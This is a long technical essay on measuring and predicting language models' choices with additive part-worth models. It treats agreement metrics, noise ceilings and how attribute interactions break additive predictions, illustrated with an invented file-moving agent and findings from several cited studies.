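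| Probability given to the predicted option | Agreement | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.160 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.170 |
| 99% | 80% | 0.93 | 0.196 |
| 50% (no favourite) | 50% | 0.69 | 0.250 |

By log loss, the predictor that says 99% is worse than one that knows nothing, because its errors are so confident.

Agreement also depends on whether the analyst compares predictions with single answers or with the majority choice. If an agent picks A 65% of the time, the best possible prediction is A, which matches 65% of its single answers and 100% of its majority choices. The 92.0% agreement that Mazeika and colleagues reported for GPT-4o was with majority choices, so it isn't comparable with the single-answer figures below.

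### Baselines and listing order

High agreement can come from something other than the attributes. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) took eleven options for running a hospital emergency department from an earlier simulation. Each option is described by its average waiting time and the weekly opening hours of a unit for minor injuries. Shorter waits always come with longer opening hours, so every choice is a trade-off. They asked two language models to choose one option from each pair in the role of a patient, a physician or the operations staff. They then fitted a logit with terms for waiting time, opening hours and position to 24 pairs and tested it on the other 31. All eleven options appear among the 24 pairs, so the test used new pairs but no new options.

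For the smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, the fitted rule matched 87.1%, 90.3% and 85.5% of the held-out choices in the three roles. A rule that used only the listing order scored the same, because both rules predicted the first option every time. Adding the attributes improved the Brier score by at most 0.006, and all three intervals for the improvement included zero. In 30 extra questions where one option was better on both attributes, the model picked the worse option six times, always when the better one was listed second. The high agreement therefore gives no evidence that the fitted trade-off is right. In two roles, the interval for the weight on waiting time ran from 0 to 1, the whole possible range.

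For the larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, adding the attributes lowered the Brier score from 0.170 to 0.095 in the patient role and from 0.213 to 0.142 in the operations role, but the improvement of 0.009 in the physician role could easily be due to chance. Boresta and colleagues also tried a separate score for each of the eleven options, but this was not consistently better than using the two attributes.

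### The limit set by inconsistency

A model that sometimes answers the same question differently can't be fully predictable. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answers. They asked the model and a sample of Americans to choose one story from each pair of written life stories, and repeated 2,051 of the questions. When GPT-5.4 answered without reasoning first, its first and second answers had a correlation of 0.83, which means about 92% were the same.

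To turn this into a noise rate, they assumed that a chooser follows a fixed preference except in a fraction ν of cases, when it answers at random. The correlation between two answers is then (1 − ν)², so

ν = 1 − √(correlation between repeated answers)

This gives ν = 8.8% for GPT-5.4. Half of the random answers match the preference by chance, so a perfect predictor would match 1 − ν/2 of all answers, or about 96%. For people, whose repeated answers had a correlation of 0.49, the limit is 85%. These limits assume that every question is equally noisy. If the chooser is certain about some questions and undecided about others, the limit is lower, though never below the share of repeated answers that agree.

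The limit also depends on what changes between repetitions. In the emergency-department study, the models gave the same answer 75% to 90% of the time when a question was repeated in the same order, but they picked the same option in only 19% to 61% of pairs when the order was reversed. An analyst who repeats questions in only one order will mistake a stable position bias for a preference.

Abdel Haq and colleagues also estimated how much GPT-5.4 values five randomly varied features, including income and age at death. They used all 29,748 choices in this regression, which left none for testing the values. (Kireyev's hotel-room coefficients also come from a fit without a separate test set.) The comparison with people's values shows whether the model's trade-offs resemble human ones, but not whether they predict the model's own choices.

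The regression explains 52% of the variance in GPT-5.4's direct choices, which is about what we'd expect from an additive chooser with GPT-5.4's level of noise. The correlation between repeated answers is 0.83, so a rule based on the stories could explain up to 83% of the variance. But the regression fits a straight line to choices that can jump from "almost never" to "almost always". Even for a perfectly consistent additive chooser, a straight line explains only about 64% of the variance if the utility differences follow a normal distribution, and 64% of 83% is 53%. Other kinds of chooser could produce the same figure, so we can't tell from it whether the additive rule holds.

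### New pairings of known options

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested an additive rule on choices they had kept out of the fitting. The options were drugs, policies or software, each described by four attributes rated low, medium or high. For drugs, the attributes were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the model had to pick the drug that would best improve a patient's outcome over five years. They kept only pairs in which each option was better than the other on at least one attribute.

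Each theme had 500 generated problems, 400 for fitting and 100 for testing. Every problem came in four versions, which combined two attribute orders with two option orders, and each model setting answered each version three times. This gave 4,800 answers for fitting and 1,200 for testing per theme and model setting. The eight settings were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with less and with more reasoning.

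They coded the levels as −1, 0 and 1 and fitted a logit for each theme and setting:

ln( P(A) / P(B) ) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Here d₁ is A's level minus B's level on the first attribute, and β₀ is the advantage of being option A, which always came first. They compared this rule with two that need no fitting. One weights all attributes equally, and the other counts the attributes on which each option is better.

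| Theme | Counting advantages | Equal weights | Fitted additive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 62.4% | 70.3% | 77.9% |
| Policy | 63.8% | 68.6% | 83.2% |
| Software | 63.9% | 68.7% | 80.0% |
| All three | 63.4% | 69.2% | 80.4% |

Overall agreement was 80.4% (95% interval 79.4% to 81.2%). Agreement varied much more between settings than between themes. Averaged over the three themes, it was 87% for GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning and 65% for the reasoning version of Ministral-3-14B. In all four model families, the setting with more reasoning was less predictable.

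The gain of 11 percentage points over equal weights is partly due to ties. Of the 2,025 possible problems of this kind, equal weights leave 513 tied and counting advantages leaves 729 tied. In a tie, both rules predict option A, which is right only about half the time if the model has no position bias. The fitted rule also has a term for position, and some of the gain could come from that term, since Freedman and Toni report no baseline based on order alone.

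Two further checks suggest that the coefficients reflect how the attributes affect the choices. When Freedman and Toni replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging or the thickness of its label border, the irrelevant attribute made the largest contribution to the fitted prediction in under 2% of cases. They also compared the coefficients with the models' own explanations, and found the explanations a poor substitute for estimated part-worths. Each answer had to name the most important attribute, but this matched the attribute with the largest fitted contribution only 61% of the time. In 314 cases from three settings where the two attributes differed, they set one of the two to "medium" in both options. This changed the choice in 60% of cases when they did it to the attribute with the largest fitted contribution, and in 31% when they did it to the attribute the model had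 named.

Across all the reorderings and samples, any two of the twelve answers to the same problem agreed 73.3% of the time. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.466, whose square root is 0.683, so a rule that always predicts the same option for a given problem could match at most about 84% of the answers. The fitted rule matched 80.4%, though the limit isn't strict for it because its position term lets it predict different options in different versions of a problem. When Freedman and Toni scored the rule against the majority of the twelve answers instead, it picked the winning option in 87.0% of problems.

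On average, then, the additive rule captured most of what was predictable, but this may not be true in every setting. The 65% accuracy for Ministral-3-14B could mean that the model answers erratically or that it consistently follows a non-additive rule. Comparing each setting's accuracy with its repeatability would help distinguish these explanations.

### How much room the test leaves for interactions

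Freedman and Toni also fitted two more flexible rules to the same data. The first is still additive, but a two-level advantage no longer has to count twice as much as a one-level advantage. The second estimates a separate choice probability for each pattern of differences, such as "two levels better on safety, one level worse on efficacy, equal on the rest", so it can capture some interactions.

| Rule | Agreement | Log loss per prompt (three answers) |
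|---|---|---|
| Additive, one coefficient per attribute | 80.39% | 1.207 |
| Additive, separate one-level and two-level advantages | 80.45% | 1.195 |
| Separate probability for each pattern of differences | 80.56% | 1.204 |

The pattern-by-pattern rule gained 0.17 percentage points over the simplest rule, or about 50 of the 28,800 test answers. Its log loss was slightly worse than that of the more flexible additive rule. Interactions may still matter in these choices, because the comparison could have failed to detect them for several reasons.

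Freedman and Toni pulled the pattern-by-pattern estimates towards the additive ones. If a pattern has n answers in the fitting data, k of them for option A, and the flexible additive rule predicts p₀, the estimate is

p = (k + λp₀) / (n + λ)

They chose λ by cross-validation, testing several values from 0.5 to 100 on parts of the fitting data. A pattern that occurs in a single problem has at most 12 answers. With λ at 100, these answers would move the estimate at most 11% of the way from the additive prediction to the observed share. This shrinkage is sensible for prediction, because 12 answers are noisy, but it hides interactions in rare patterns. If a pattern doesn't occur in the fitting data, the estimate is p₀. This applies to about one test problem in six, assuming all possible problems were equally likely to be drawn.

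A more serious limitation is that all three rules use only the differences between the options and ignore the levels they share. For example, the file-moving agent with the 0.5PR term reverses its preference between a fast, irreversible option and a slow, reversible one of equal cost depending on whether both are approved or neither is. In both cases, the fast option is better on speed, worse on reversibility, and equal on approval and cost, so the pattern-by-pattern rule would average the two cases and miss the reversal, however many answers it had.

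Coding by differences also requires the additive rules to count a change from low to medium safety exactly as much as a change from medium to high. The additive rule with a separate part-worth for each level doesn't have this restriction, so it might predict better than any of the three rules in the table.

### New combinations

Four attributes with three levels each make 81 profiles. The profile that is low on everything and the one that is high on everything can't appear in a trade-off, which leaves 79. The 400 fitting problems contain 800 profiles, or about ten appearances each. If Freedman and Toni drew the profiles uniformly, there is at least a 95% chance that all 79 appeared in the fitting data. (This is calculated from their sampling procedure, not counted from the data they released.) The 80.4% therefore measures accuracy on new pairings of known profiles.

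No published study of a language model appears to have deliberately held out whole profiles and reported how well part-worths predicted choices involving them. The best indirect evidence comes from Freedman and Toni's second experiment, in which models chose between cybersecurity plans for a hospital. The plans had six attributes, including threat reduction, speed of deployment and continuity of service, each with three levels. The additive rule, fitted to 400 problems and tested on another 100, matched 84.7% of GPT-5-mini's held-out choices and 89.0% of Qwen3-14B's, with extended reasoning off for both models. The limits on accuracy, calculated from how often each model's answers to the same problem agreed, are about 90% and 92%.

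Six attributes with three levels each make 729 profiles, too many for 400 problems to cover. If Freedman and Toni drew the 100 test problems in the same way as those 400, about a third of the profiles in the test were new, and about 55 of the test problems contained at least one new profile. Even if the rule was right on every answer to the other 45 problems, it must have been right on about 72% of the answers to these 55 for GPT-5-mini and 80% for Qwen3-14B to reach the reported totals. The true figures are probably higher, since no rule can match every answer of a noisy chooser. Freedman and Toni don't report accuracy separately for new and old profiles, but their data should allow it.

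Even this would be an easy test, because a profile that is missing by chance is new only as a combination of all six levels. Any two of its levels appear together in roughly 90 of the 800 profiles used for fitting, so the fitting data reflect every two-way interaction. Predictions are more likely to fail when a pair of levels never appears together in the fitting data, as when an experimenter leaves out every option that is both unapproved and irreversible. To test this, the analyst can remove all profiles with a particular pair of levels, fit the part-worths to the rest, and predict choices that involve the removed profiles.

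Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, tested utility curves rather than part-worths, on options that were mostly new. They had six small open models choose between lotteries with randomly generated prizes and probabilities. They then fitted several families of utility curves to the choices, multiplying each prize's utility by its probability rather than adding the two. On separately generated lotteries, the best curve for each model predicted from 60% of the choices, for a Llama model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, to 94%, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

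Wang and colleagues warn that many earlier studies interpreted fitted utilities without closely checking whether they predicted the model's choices. The fitting procedure returns a definite curve even when that curve predicts only 60% of choices, barely better than a coin toss. All six models scored as having average risk tolerance on a standard questionnaire, so it didn't reveal the problem. The same warning applies to part-worths. An analyst who finds low accuracy on new profiles should first repeat some of the test questions. If the repeated answers disagree about as often as the predictions fail, a better rule can't help much, but if they nearly always agree, the rule is wrong.

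## How interactions make additive predictions fail

When two attributes interact, an analyst can estimate every main effect correctly and still predict the wrong choice, because each attribute's part-worths are only averages of effects that differ from option to option. The size of the resulting error depends largely on which choices the analyst wants to predict.

### Correct part-worths, wrong choice

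Suppose that the file-moving agent cares less about reversibility once the user has approved what it is doing:

U = 0.4T + 1.0P + 0.3C + 0.6R − 0.5PR

Making an irreversible option reversible now adds 2 × (0.6 − 0.5P) to its utility, which is 2.2 without approval and 0.2 with it. The average is 1.2, the same as for the additive agent. Frank Yates worked out the general arithmetic in 1935, as Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026) recount in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*. He defined the interaction as half the difference between an attribute's two conditional effects, which are its effects at each level of the other attribute. Each conditional effect is then the main effect plus or minus the interaction, here 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2 with approval and 1.2 + 1.0 = 2.2 without.

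Suppose the analyst can observe the exact utilities, without noise, of the eight profiles in the half fraction. The four reversible profiles have an average utility of 0.6, and the four irreversible ones average −0.6. Half the difference between these averages is 0.6, the correct coefficient for reversibility. The interaction doesn't change this estimate because two of the four reversible profiles are approved and lose 0.5, while the other two are not approved and gain 0.5. The same cancellation gives the correct values of 0.4, 1.0 and 0.3 for the other attributes.

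Now the analyst uses these coefficients to predict a choice between two profiles outside the half fraction, V and Y.

| | V: fast, approved, cheap, irreversible | Y: slow, approved, cheap, reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Utility under the additive rule | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Contribution of −0.5PR | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| True utility | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The additive rule gives Y 1.2 for being reversible and V 0.8 for its advantage in speed. It therefore puts Y ahead by 0.4 and predicts that the agent will choose Y 60% of the time. But both options are approved, so reversibility is worth only 0.2. V actually leads by 0.6, and the agent chooses Y only 35% of the time.

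The rule is also wrong by 0.5 for each of the eight tested profiles. An analyst could notice this error from the profiles' utilities, but not from the choices in mirror-image pairs alone, because the interaction cancels within each pair.

### How a good overall score hides the error

A common summary of fit is the share of the variance in utility that the main effects explain. For two-level attributes coded +1 and −1, with every combination equally common, this share is easy to calculate. Any product of different attributes is +1 in half of the profiles and −1 in the other half, so it averages zero. The agent's utility therefore also averages zero, and its variance is the average of U². Multiplying out U² gives squares such as (0.4T)², which is always 0.16 because T² = 1, and cross terms such as 2 × 0.4 × 1.0 × TP, which average zero. Only the squares remain:

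Var(U) = 0.4² + 1.0² + 0.3² + 0.6² + 0.5² = 1.86

With any number of balanced two-level attributes, the variance is likewise the sum of the squared coefficients, including the interaction coefficients. The agent's four main effects contribute 1.61 of the total 1.86, so the additive rule explains 87% of the variance. Squaring makes the interaction look minor, because its coefficient is half as large as approval's but it contributes only a quarter as much variance.

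The additive rule predicts the wrong favourite in only six of the 120 pairs that the 16 profiles form. In one more pair, the options are truly tied, but the rule predicts a 73% share for one of them. The rule is less accurate at predicting shares than favourites. In the 64 pairs whose options differ in approval or reversibility but not both, the predicted log-odds are off by 1, and the predicted shares are off by 14 percentage points on average.

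Four of the six reversals also fall where a user might most want a prediction. Suppose all the options are approved, and the user wants to know when the agent will give up reversibility for a faster or cheaper transfer. In five pairs, the irreversible option is faster, cheaper or both, and worse on neither. The agent prefers the irreversible option in all five, because speed is worth 0.8 to it and cost 0.6, but reversibility only 0.2. The additive rule gives reversibility a weight of 1.2, so it predicts the reversible option unless the other is both faster and cheaper, and is wrong for four of the five pairs.

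Much of the 87% comes from correctly predicting that approved options usually beat unapproved ones. Among the eight approved profiles, the variance in utility is 0.26 and the variance of the rule's errors is 0.25, so the rule predicts these utilities hardly better than if it gave every profile the same number. A suite can therefore have a high overall score and be nearly useless for the options an agent will meet in practice.

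### Forms of interaction

Two attributes can interact in several ways, and each produces different mistakes. Each cell in the tables below shows the true utility, with the other attributes held fixed, followed in brackets by the additive rule's estimate from a balanced suite. The examples are invented and have an interaction coefficient of 0.5 or −0.5, so every estimate is off by 0.5.

If the suite leaves out one of the four combinations, the entire error falls on that combination. In these examples the error is 2.0, as it was when the experimenter excluded unapproved, irreversible options.

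In *gating*, one attribute matters only if another has a particular level. For example, an agent might never care how fast an unapproved transfer is:

| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Not approved** | 0.0 (−0.5) | 0.0 (0.5) |
| **Approved** | 1.0 (1.5) | 3.0 (2.5) |

The additive rule assigns speed a value of 1.0 whether or not the options are approved, so it predicts that the agent will choose the fast option 73% of the time in both cases. The agent actually chooses it 88% of the time when both options are approved and 50% of the time when neither is. The rule therefore underrates fast, approved options and overrates fast, unapproved ones. An experimenter who had tested every combination except fast and approved would predict a utility of 1.0 for it instead of 3.0.

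Berrington de González and Cox describe a similar pattern in medicine in *Interpretation of interaction* (2007). In one study, the risk of Parkinson's disease among men who drank at least six cups of coffee a week was about a third of the risk among men who drank none, but there was no evidence of such a difference among women. They consider an effect averaged over both sexes meaningless here. A part-worth for speed in the table above has the same weakness, since it describes neither the approved options nor the unapproved ones.

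*Saturation* means that two advantages together add less than the sum of what each adds alone. The agent that chose between V and Y is an example, since approval and reversibility partly substitute for each other. Setting the utility of an option with neither at zero gives

| | Irreversible | Reversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Not approved** | 0.0 (0.5) | 2.2 (1.7) |
| **Approved** | 3.0 (2.5) | 3.2 (3.7) |

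The additive rule overrates options with both safeguards or neither, and underrates options with exactly one. When two options differ only in reversibility, it predicts a 77% share for the reversible one. The true share is 55% if both options are approved and 90% if neither is. If the experimenter had never tested an option with both safeguards, adding 2.2 for reversibility and 3.0 for approval would predict 5.2, when the true value is 3.2.

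Saturation, like other interactions, can be present on one scale and absent on another. Berrington de González and Cox discuss a study of smoking, asbestos and lung cancer. Compared with people exposed to neither, the estimated risk was 21.7 times as high for people who only smoked, 10.2 times as high for people exposed only to asbestos, and 43.1 times as high for people exposed to both. If the two effects multiplied, the last figure would be 221, so the combined effect was much less than the sum of the separate effects on a log scale, which is close to log-odds when a disease is rare. On the scale of the risk itself, the combined figure was slightly more than the 30.9 that addition gives, though the excess was not statistically significant.

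In *synergy*, two advantages add more together than they do separately. An agent might care a little about speed and about cost, but strongly prefer a way of moving the files that is both fast and cheap:

| | Dear | Cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | 0.0 (−0.5) | 0.5 (1.0) |
| **Fast** | 1.0 (1.5) | 3.5 (3.0) |

The rule underrates the option that is both cheap and fast and the option that is neither, and it overrates the options with only one of these advantages. For two slow options that differ in cost, it predicts that the agent will choose the cheaper one 82% of the time, but the true figure is 62%. It also predicts 82% for two fast options, where the true figure is 92%.

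Synergy is especially easy to miss when an experimenter changes one attribute at a time. The statistician George Box described how engineers at the bearing manufacturer SKF tested a new shape for a bearing's outer ring and a heat treatment for its inner ring. The relative lifetime was 18 with neither change, 23 with the new shape alone, 21 with the heat treatment alone and 106 with both. Adding the two gains to the original lifetime gives only 26, and compounding them as percentages gives only 27.

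An agent with a *crossover* in its preferences might choose a fast transfer if it is reversible, but a slow one if it is irreversible, because a slow transfer leaves more time to stop it:

| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Irreversible** | 1.0 (0.5) | 0.0 (0.5) |
| **Reversible** | 2.0 (2.5) | 3.0 (2.5) |

Speed has a main effect of zero here, so the additive rule predicts a 50% share for the fast option in both rows. The true shares are 27% when both options are irreversible and 73% when both are reversible. The rule overrates fast, irreversible options and slow, reversible ones, and underrates the other two combinations. An analyst who drops attributes with small main effects would remove speed from the suite, although it affects every choice in the table. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) warns that effects averaged over the other attributes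 can miss important interactions, and presents a test of whether an attribute matters at all.

Walwyn and colleagues give a real case that looks like a crossover, from a trial of text messages for people trying to stop smoking. Some messages were meant to improve people's capability to quit, and others their opportunity. One month later, 41% of those who had received neither kind reported not smoking, compared with 43% of those who had received either kind alone and 31% of those who had received both. Someone who had only tested each kind separately would have predicted 45% for the combination. The two-point gains could easily be due to chance, but the interaction was statistically significant, so the messages may have had no effect separately and done harm together.

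Changing the interaction coefficient can turn one of these forms into another. If the agent's −0.5PR became −0.6PR, reversibility would add nothing to the value of approved options, which is gating. With −0.7PR, the agent would prefer irreversible options among those the user had approved, which is a crossover. Berrington de González and Cox regard crossovers as relatively rare, but warn that accepting only crossovers as evidence of interaction would miss important cases. The saturation in the example is one such case, because neither approval nor reversibility ever becomes a disadvantage.

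### When the part-worths themselves are biased

So far the main effects have been correct. This depends on the design. If the analyst leaves out an interaction with coefficient b and fits the main effects to utilities by least squares, the expected estimate for attribute j is

estimated w(j) = w(j) + b × d(j)

where d(j) is the coefficient of attribute j in a regression of the interaction's column on the main-effect columns. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) derives a similar bias for experiments on probability judgements and notes that the d's are properties of the design, not of the person who answers. In a balanced full factorial they are all zero. This is why, as Walwyn and colleagues show, adding the interactions to the regression leaves the estimated main effects unchanged.

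In a resolution III design, a d can be 1. With the rule C = P×R from the earlier example, the estimated cost coefficient then includes the interaction's whole coefficient, so it is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The analyst would conclude that the agent prefers expensive transfers. If two options differ only in cost, the additive rule predicts a 40% share for the cheap one, while its true share is 65%.

*Optimal two-level choice designs for the main effects and specified interaction effects* (2015) reports that most earlier work on optimal choice designs assumed main effects only, which makes this risk easy to overlook. One remedy is to add the mirror image of every profile in the design. The added profiles follow the rule C = −P×R, so on their own they would give a cost estimate of 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. Averaging this with the original estimate of −0.2 gives the correct value, 0.3. *Optimal two-level designs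 for partial profile choice experiments* (2015) proves that adding mirror images makes an optimal main-effects design optimal even when two-way interactions exist, as long as there are no higher-order interactions.

Unequal numbers of profiles cause a milder bias. Zhao and Ding (2021), in *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments*, prove that with two two-level attributes, an additive regression gives a weighted average of the two conditional effects. If n(UI) is the number of unapproved, irreversible profiles and n(UR) the number of unapproved, reversible ones, then the weight on reversibility's effect among approved options is

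(1/n(UI) + 1/n(UR)) / (the sum of 1/n over all four combinations)

The agent's preferences are the same in every row of this table, but the estimated value of reversibility changes with the mix of profiles.

| Approved, reversible | Approved, irreversible | Unapproved, reversible | Unapproved, irreversible | Weight on the effect among approved options | Estimated value of reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
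| 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 1.20 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 67% | 0.87 |
| 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 0.60 |

As the number of unapproved, irreversible profiles falls towards zero, the weight approaches 100% and the estimate approaches 0.2. An experimenter who includes few such profiles because they seem alarming would therefore conclude that reversibility hardly affects the agent's choices, even though the agent chooses the reversible option 90% of the time when neither option is approved.

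A suite may deliberately use an unequal mix of approved and unapproved options. If 80% of the agent's future options will be approved, a suite with the same share gives reversibility an average value of 0.6, which suits those options better than the 1.2 from an equal mix. But the average is still wrong for individual choices. When two options have the same approval status, reversibility is worth 0.2 if both are approved and 2.2 if neither is.

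Field experiments in economics show how much estimates can change when interactions are included. Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025), in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, found that 19 of 27 factorial experiments in leading journals left interactions out of their main analysis. Adding the interactions to the 15 with available data changed the estimates by a median of 96% and changed the sign of about 26% of them. Not all of this change is bias, because the new estimates measure each treatment's effect when the other treatments are absent, whereas the original estimates averaged over the other treatments. The new estimates are also noisier, and noise alone can change the estimated sign of a small effect.

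Muralidharan and colleagues think the averages are rarely relevant to policy, while Walwyn and colleagues defend them as legitimate to estimate, especially when the aim is to improve a treatment with several components. To predict a choice when the interaction is large, the analyst needs the effect at the levels the two options actually have, rather than the average or the effect at one fixed baseline.

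Even a balanced suite can give biased part-worths when the analyst fits a logit to choices instead of a linear regression to utilities. Suppose the options in each pair differ only in reversibility, with both approved in half of the pairs and neither approved in the other half. The agent chooses the reversible option 55% of the time in the first half and 90% in the second, or 72.5% overall. The additive logit matches this overall share by estimating the value of reversibility at ln(0.725/0.275), or about 0.97, instead of 1.2. The omitted interaction acts like extra noise and shrinks the estimate. Mirror-image pairs would still give 1.2.

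## Interactions measured in language models

The file-moving agent's interactions are invented numbers, so they don't show how large interactions are in real models. Four studies from 2026 compared language models' behaviour with an additive prediction. The models rated people from descriptions, recommended films, scored summaries or picked verdicts, but none chose between two options described by the same attributes. An interaction in one of the outcomes these studies measured may shrink or vanish on another scale.

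### Ratings of described people

Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) wrote 10,000 short descriptions of invented Indian people for *LLM GerryMandering*. Each description gave the person's gender identity, age, sexual orientation, economic class, religion and caste, and placed them in an everyday scene, such as a ferry landing. These attributes varied almost independently, except that each person's caste had to occur in their religion. Thirteen open models with up to 24 billion parameters, and the larger DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rated every person on 82 questionnaire items, such as "This person is the life of the party", using scales of 1 to 5 or 0 to 3.

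The additive prediction came from a linear regression with one coefficient for every level of every attribute. These coefficients work like part-worths, except that they add up to a rating instead of a log-odds. For each pair of levels, such as poor and Muslim, Rahul and colleagues took everyone with both levels and averaged the differences between the actual and the predicted ratings. If the two levels don't interact, the differences cancel apart from noise. Each person has many ratings, so the average difference is a list of numbers, and its length measures the interaction:

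δ(a, b) = length of the average of (actual ratings − additive prediction) over everyone with levels a and b

They tested 738 pairs of levels, each shared by at least 50 people.

Many earlier audits of language models use another criterion. They report an interaction when a combination lies further from the average than either of its levels does alone. But simple addition can satisfy this criterion. For the additive file-moving agent, approval adds 2.0 to an option's utility and reversibility adds 1.2. An option with both gains 3.2, more than either adds alone, and nothing interacts. With several outcomes, let u be the larger of the two shifts and v the smaller. Then

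|u + v|² − |u|² = |v|² + 2u·v

The right-hand side is positive unless the two shifts point in strongly opposed directions, which for shifts of equal length means more than 120° apart. An additive combination is therefore usually misclassified as an interaction.

The analyst also needs to know how large δ can get by chance. Earlier audits often shuffle the identities among the people, which destroys the separate effect of each attribute along with any interaction. A pair of levels can then stand out simply because gender matters on its own. Rahul and colleagues used a procedure that keeps the separate effects:

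1. Keep each person's additive prediction, flip the sign of the leftover difference at random, and add it back. An interaction pushes everyone with both levels the same way, so flipping about half of them cancels it.
2. Refit the additive model and recalculate δ for every pair of levels. Repeat this 2,000 times.
3. Put all the δ values on a common scale, because small groups vary more by chance, and record the largest value in each simulated data set.
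4. Flag a real pair if its value exceeds 95% of these maximums.

Comparing each pair with the maximums is meant to keep the chance of any false flags at 5%. Testing 738 additive pairs separately at the 5% level would produce about 37 false flags.

The error rates were checked with 150 data sets built from three models' real answers, with the separate effects kept and all interactions removed. Interactions between gender identity and orientation were then added, with a size of one standard deviation of the leftover differences.

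| Criterion | How chance was simulated | False flags per data set with no interactions | Such data sets with a false flag | Added interactions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further from the average than either level | Shuffled identities | 66.1 | 100% | 48% |
| Further from the average than either level | Flipped signs | 0.03 | 2.7% | 32% |
| Distance from the additive prediction | Flipped signs | 0.09 | 8.7% | 84% |

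The 84% somewhat overstates how well the additive test works, because the added pattern consisted of pairs that the same test had flagged in real answers. The test detected a single interaction of 0.4 standard deviations only 38% to 53% of the time, depending on the interaction's direction, so a pair it did not flag may still interact.

### Which pairs interacted

The test flagged an average of 22 of the 738 pairs (3.0%) when Rahul and colleagues combined the items into nine trait scores, and 55 (7.5%) when they used the items separately. The usual criterion with shuffled identities flagged 52 pairs on the trait scores, only about nine of which were among the 22.

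The 3.0% figure makes additivity look safer than it is. Of the 738 pairs, 511 involve one of 31 castes. The groups in these pairs are small, many with fewer than 100 people, compared with about 830 for each combination of gender identity and orientation. Almost none of the flagged pairs involve caste. Based on the published list of flagged pairs, about 9% of the other 227 pairs interacted on the trait scores and about 22% on the separate items.

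Gender identity and orientation had the strongest interaction on the trait scores in every model, and their 12 pairs of levels received a third of all flags. "Transgender person" interacted with both "queer" and "heterosexual" in all 13 open models, and "man" interacted with "queer" in 12. These interactions aren't independent, because one strong interaction also distorts the additive prediction for other pairs that share one of its levels. When Rahul and colleagues added a term for queer transgender people to the regression, the interaction between "man" and "queer" remained in only four of the 12 models.

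The effects were small in questionnaire points. On an anxiety scale from 0 to 21, a typical model rated queer transgender people 0.28 points lower than the additive prediction. The interaction stood out because it affected many items at once.

To test particular pairs more directly, the researchers took the same descriptions and changed only two labels, which gives four versions of each person. The interaction is then

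(both labels changed) − (only the first changed) − (only the second changed) + (neither changed)

As a baseline, they changed "adult" to "senior citizen" and "middle class" to "upper middle class", two small changes that they didn't expect to interact. The interaction was small but not zero. Changing "man" to "transgender person" and "heterosexual" to "queer" produced an interaction about five times as large, and it exceeded the baseline in all 13 models. Changing "man" to "woman" and "heterosexual" to "queer" produced an interaction that clearly exceeded the baseline in only five models.

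Changing "Brahmin" to "Dalit" and "rich" to "poor working class" produced an interaction about as large as the one between gender identity and orientation, and exceeded the yardstick in 12 of the 13 models. The main test had flagged poor Dalits in only two models on the separate items and in none on the trait scores, because the random sample contained too few poor Dalits to reveal the interaction. An experimenter who tests 40 of 4,096 profiles has the same problem with nearly every combination.

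### Rounding and wording

The 0.09 figure applies to continuous answers, whereas the models gave whole numbers. Rounding can create interactions by itself. Suppose a person's underlying score is 2.2 and each of two labels adds 0.2. Either label alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, while both together give 2.6, which rounds to 3. The labels therefore interact in the rounded answers, even though their effects on the underlying score are additive.

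On rounded data with no underlying interactions, the test flagged at least one pair in 40% of data sets. The rate was 20% when Rahul and colleagues ignored pairs in which rounding alone should create a detectable interaction. They then made the average answers exactly additive but kept the rounded noise, and the rate fell to 4.7%. This shows that the test works as intended on rounded noise, and that the extra flags are real departures from additivity on the answer scale. Rounding probably doesn't explain most of the flags on real answers, since it created only about three detectable interactions per data set, compared with the 55 flagged on the separate items. The researchers also fitted models that treat the answers as ordered categories, and the three main interactions kept the same directions in those models.

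A choice between two options rounds even more coarsely, because it reduces a difference in utility to "A" or "B". Suppose an additive agent makes no errors, and an option trails its competitor by 2.5. Gaining approval would add 2.0 and gaining reversibility would add 1.2, so the choice changes only if the option gains both. An auditor would be wrong to call this an interaction, because the two gains simply add. The published method HInter uses a similar rule, reporting a hidden failure when two changes alter the answer together but neither does alone. When Rahul and colleagues applied it to simulated additive data, it flagged nearly every item. Fitting log-odds to repeated or varied choices avoids this mistake if the logit formula describes the noise well.

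When the researchers reworded every prompt, the main pairs still interacted in most models, but the lower anxiety ratings for queer transgender people remained in only a few. About half of all flagged pairs were flagged again in a new sample of people.

An interaction is hard to use for prediction when its sign is unstable. If the file-moving agent's interaction is +0.5 with the wording used in practice, an additive rule is wrong by 0.5 for each profile. Adding an interaction of −0.5, estimated from another wording, increases the error to 1.0. Knowing that two attributes interact therefore justifies more tests, but it isn't sufficient to correct a forecast.

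### Two cues in one conversation

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) studies cues about a user instead of labels on a described person. GPT-4o wrote conversations that hinted at the user's race, gender or age through details such as foods, hobbies and slang, without naming the identity. Each conversation had a matching neutral version and ended with a request for five films. Five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters made the recommendations.

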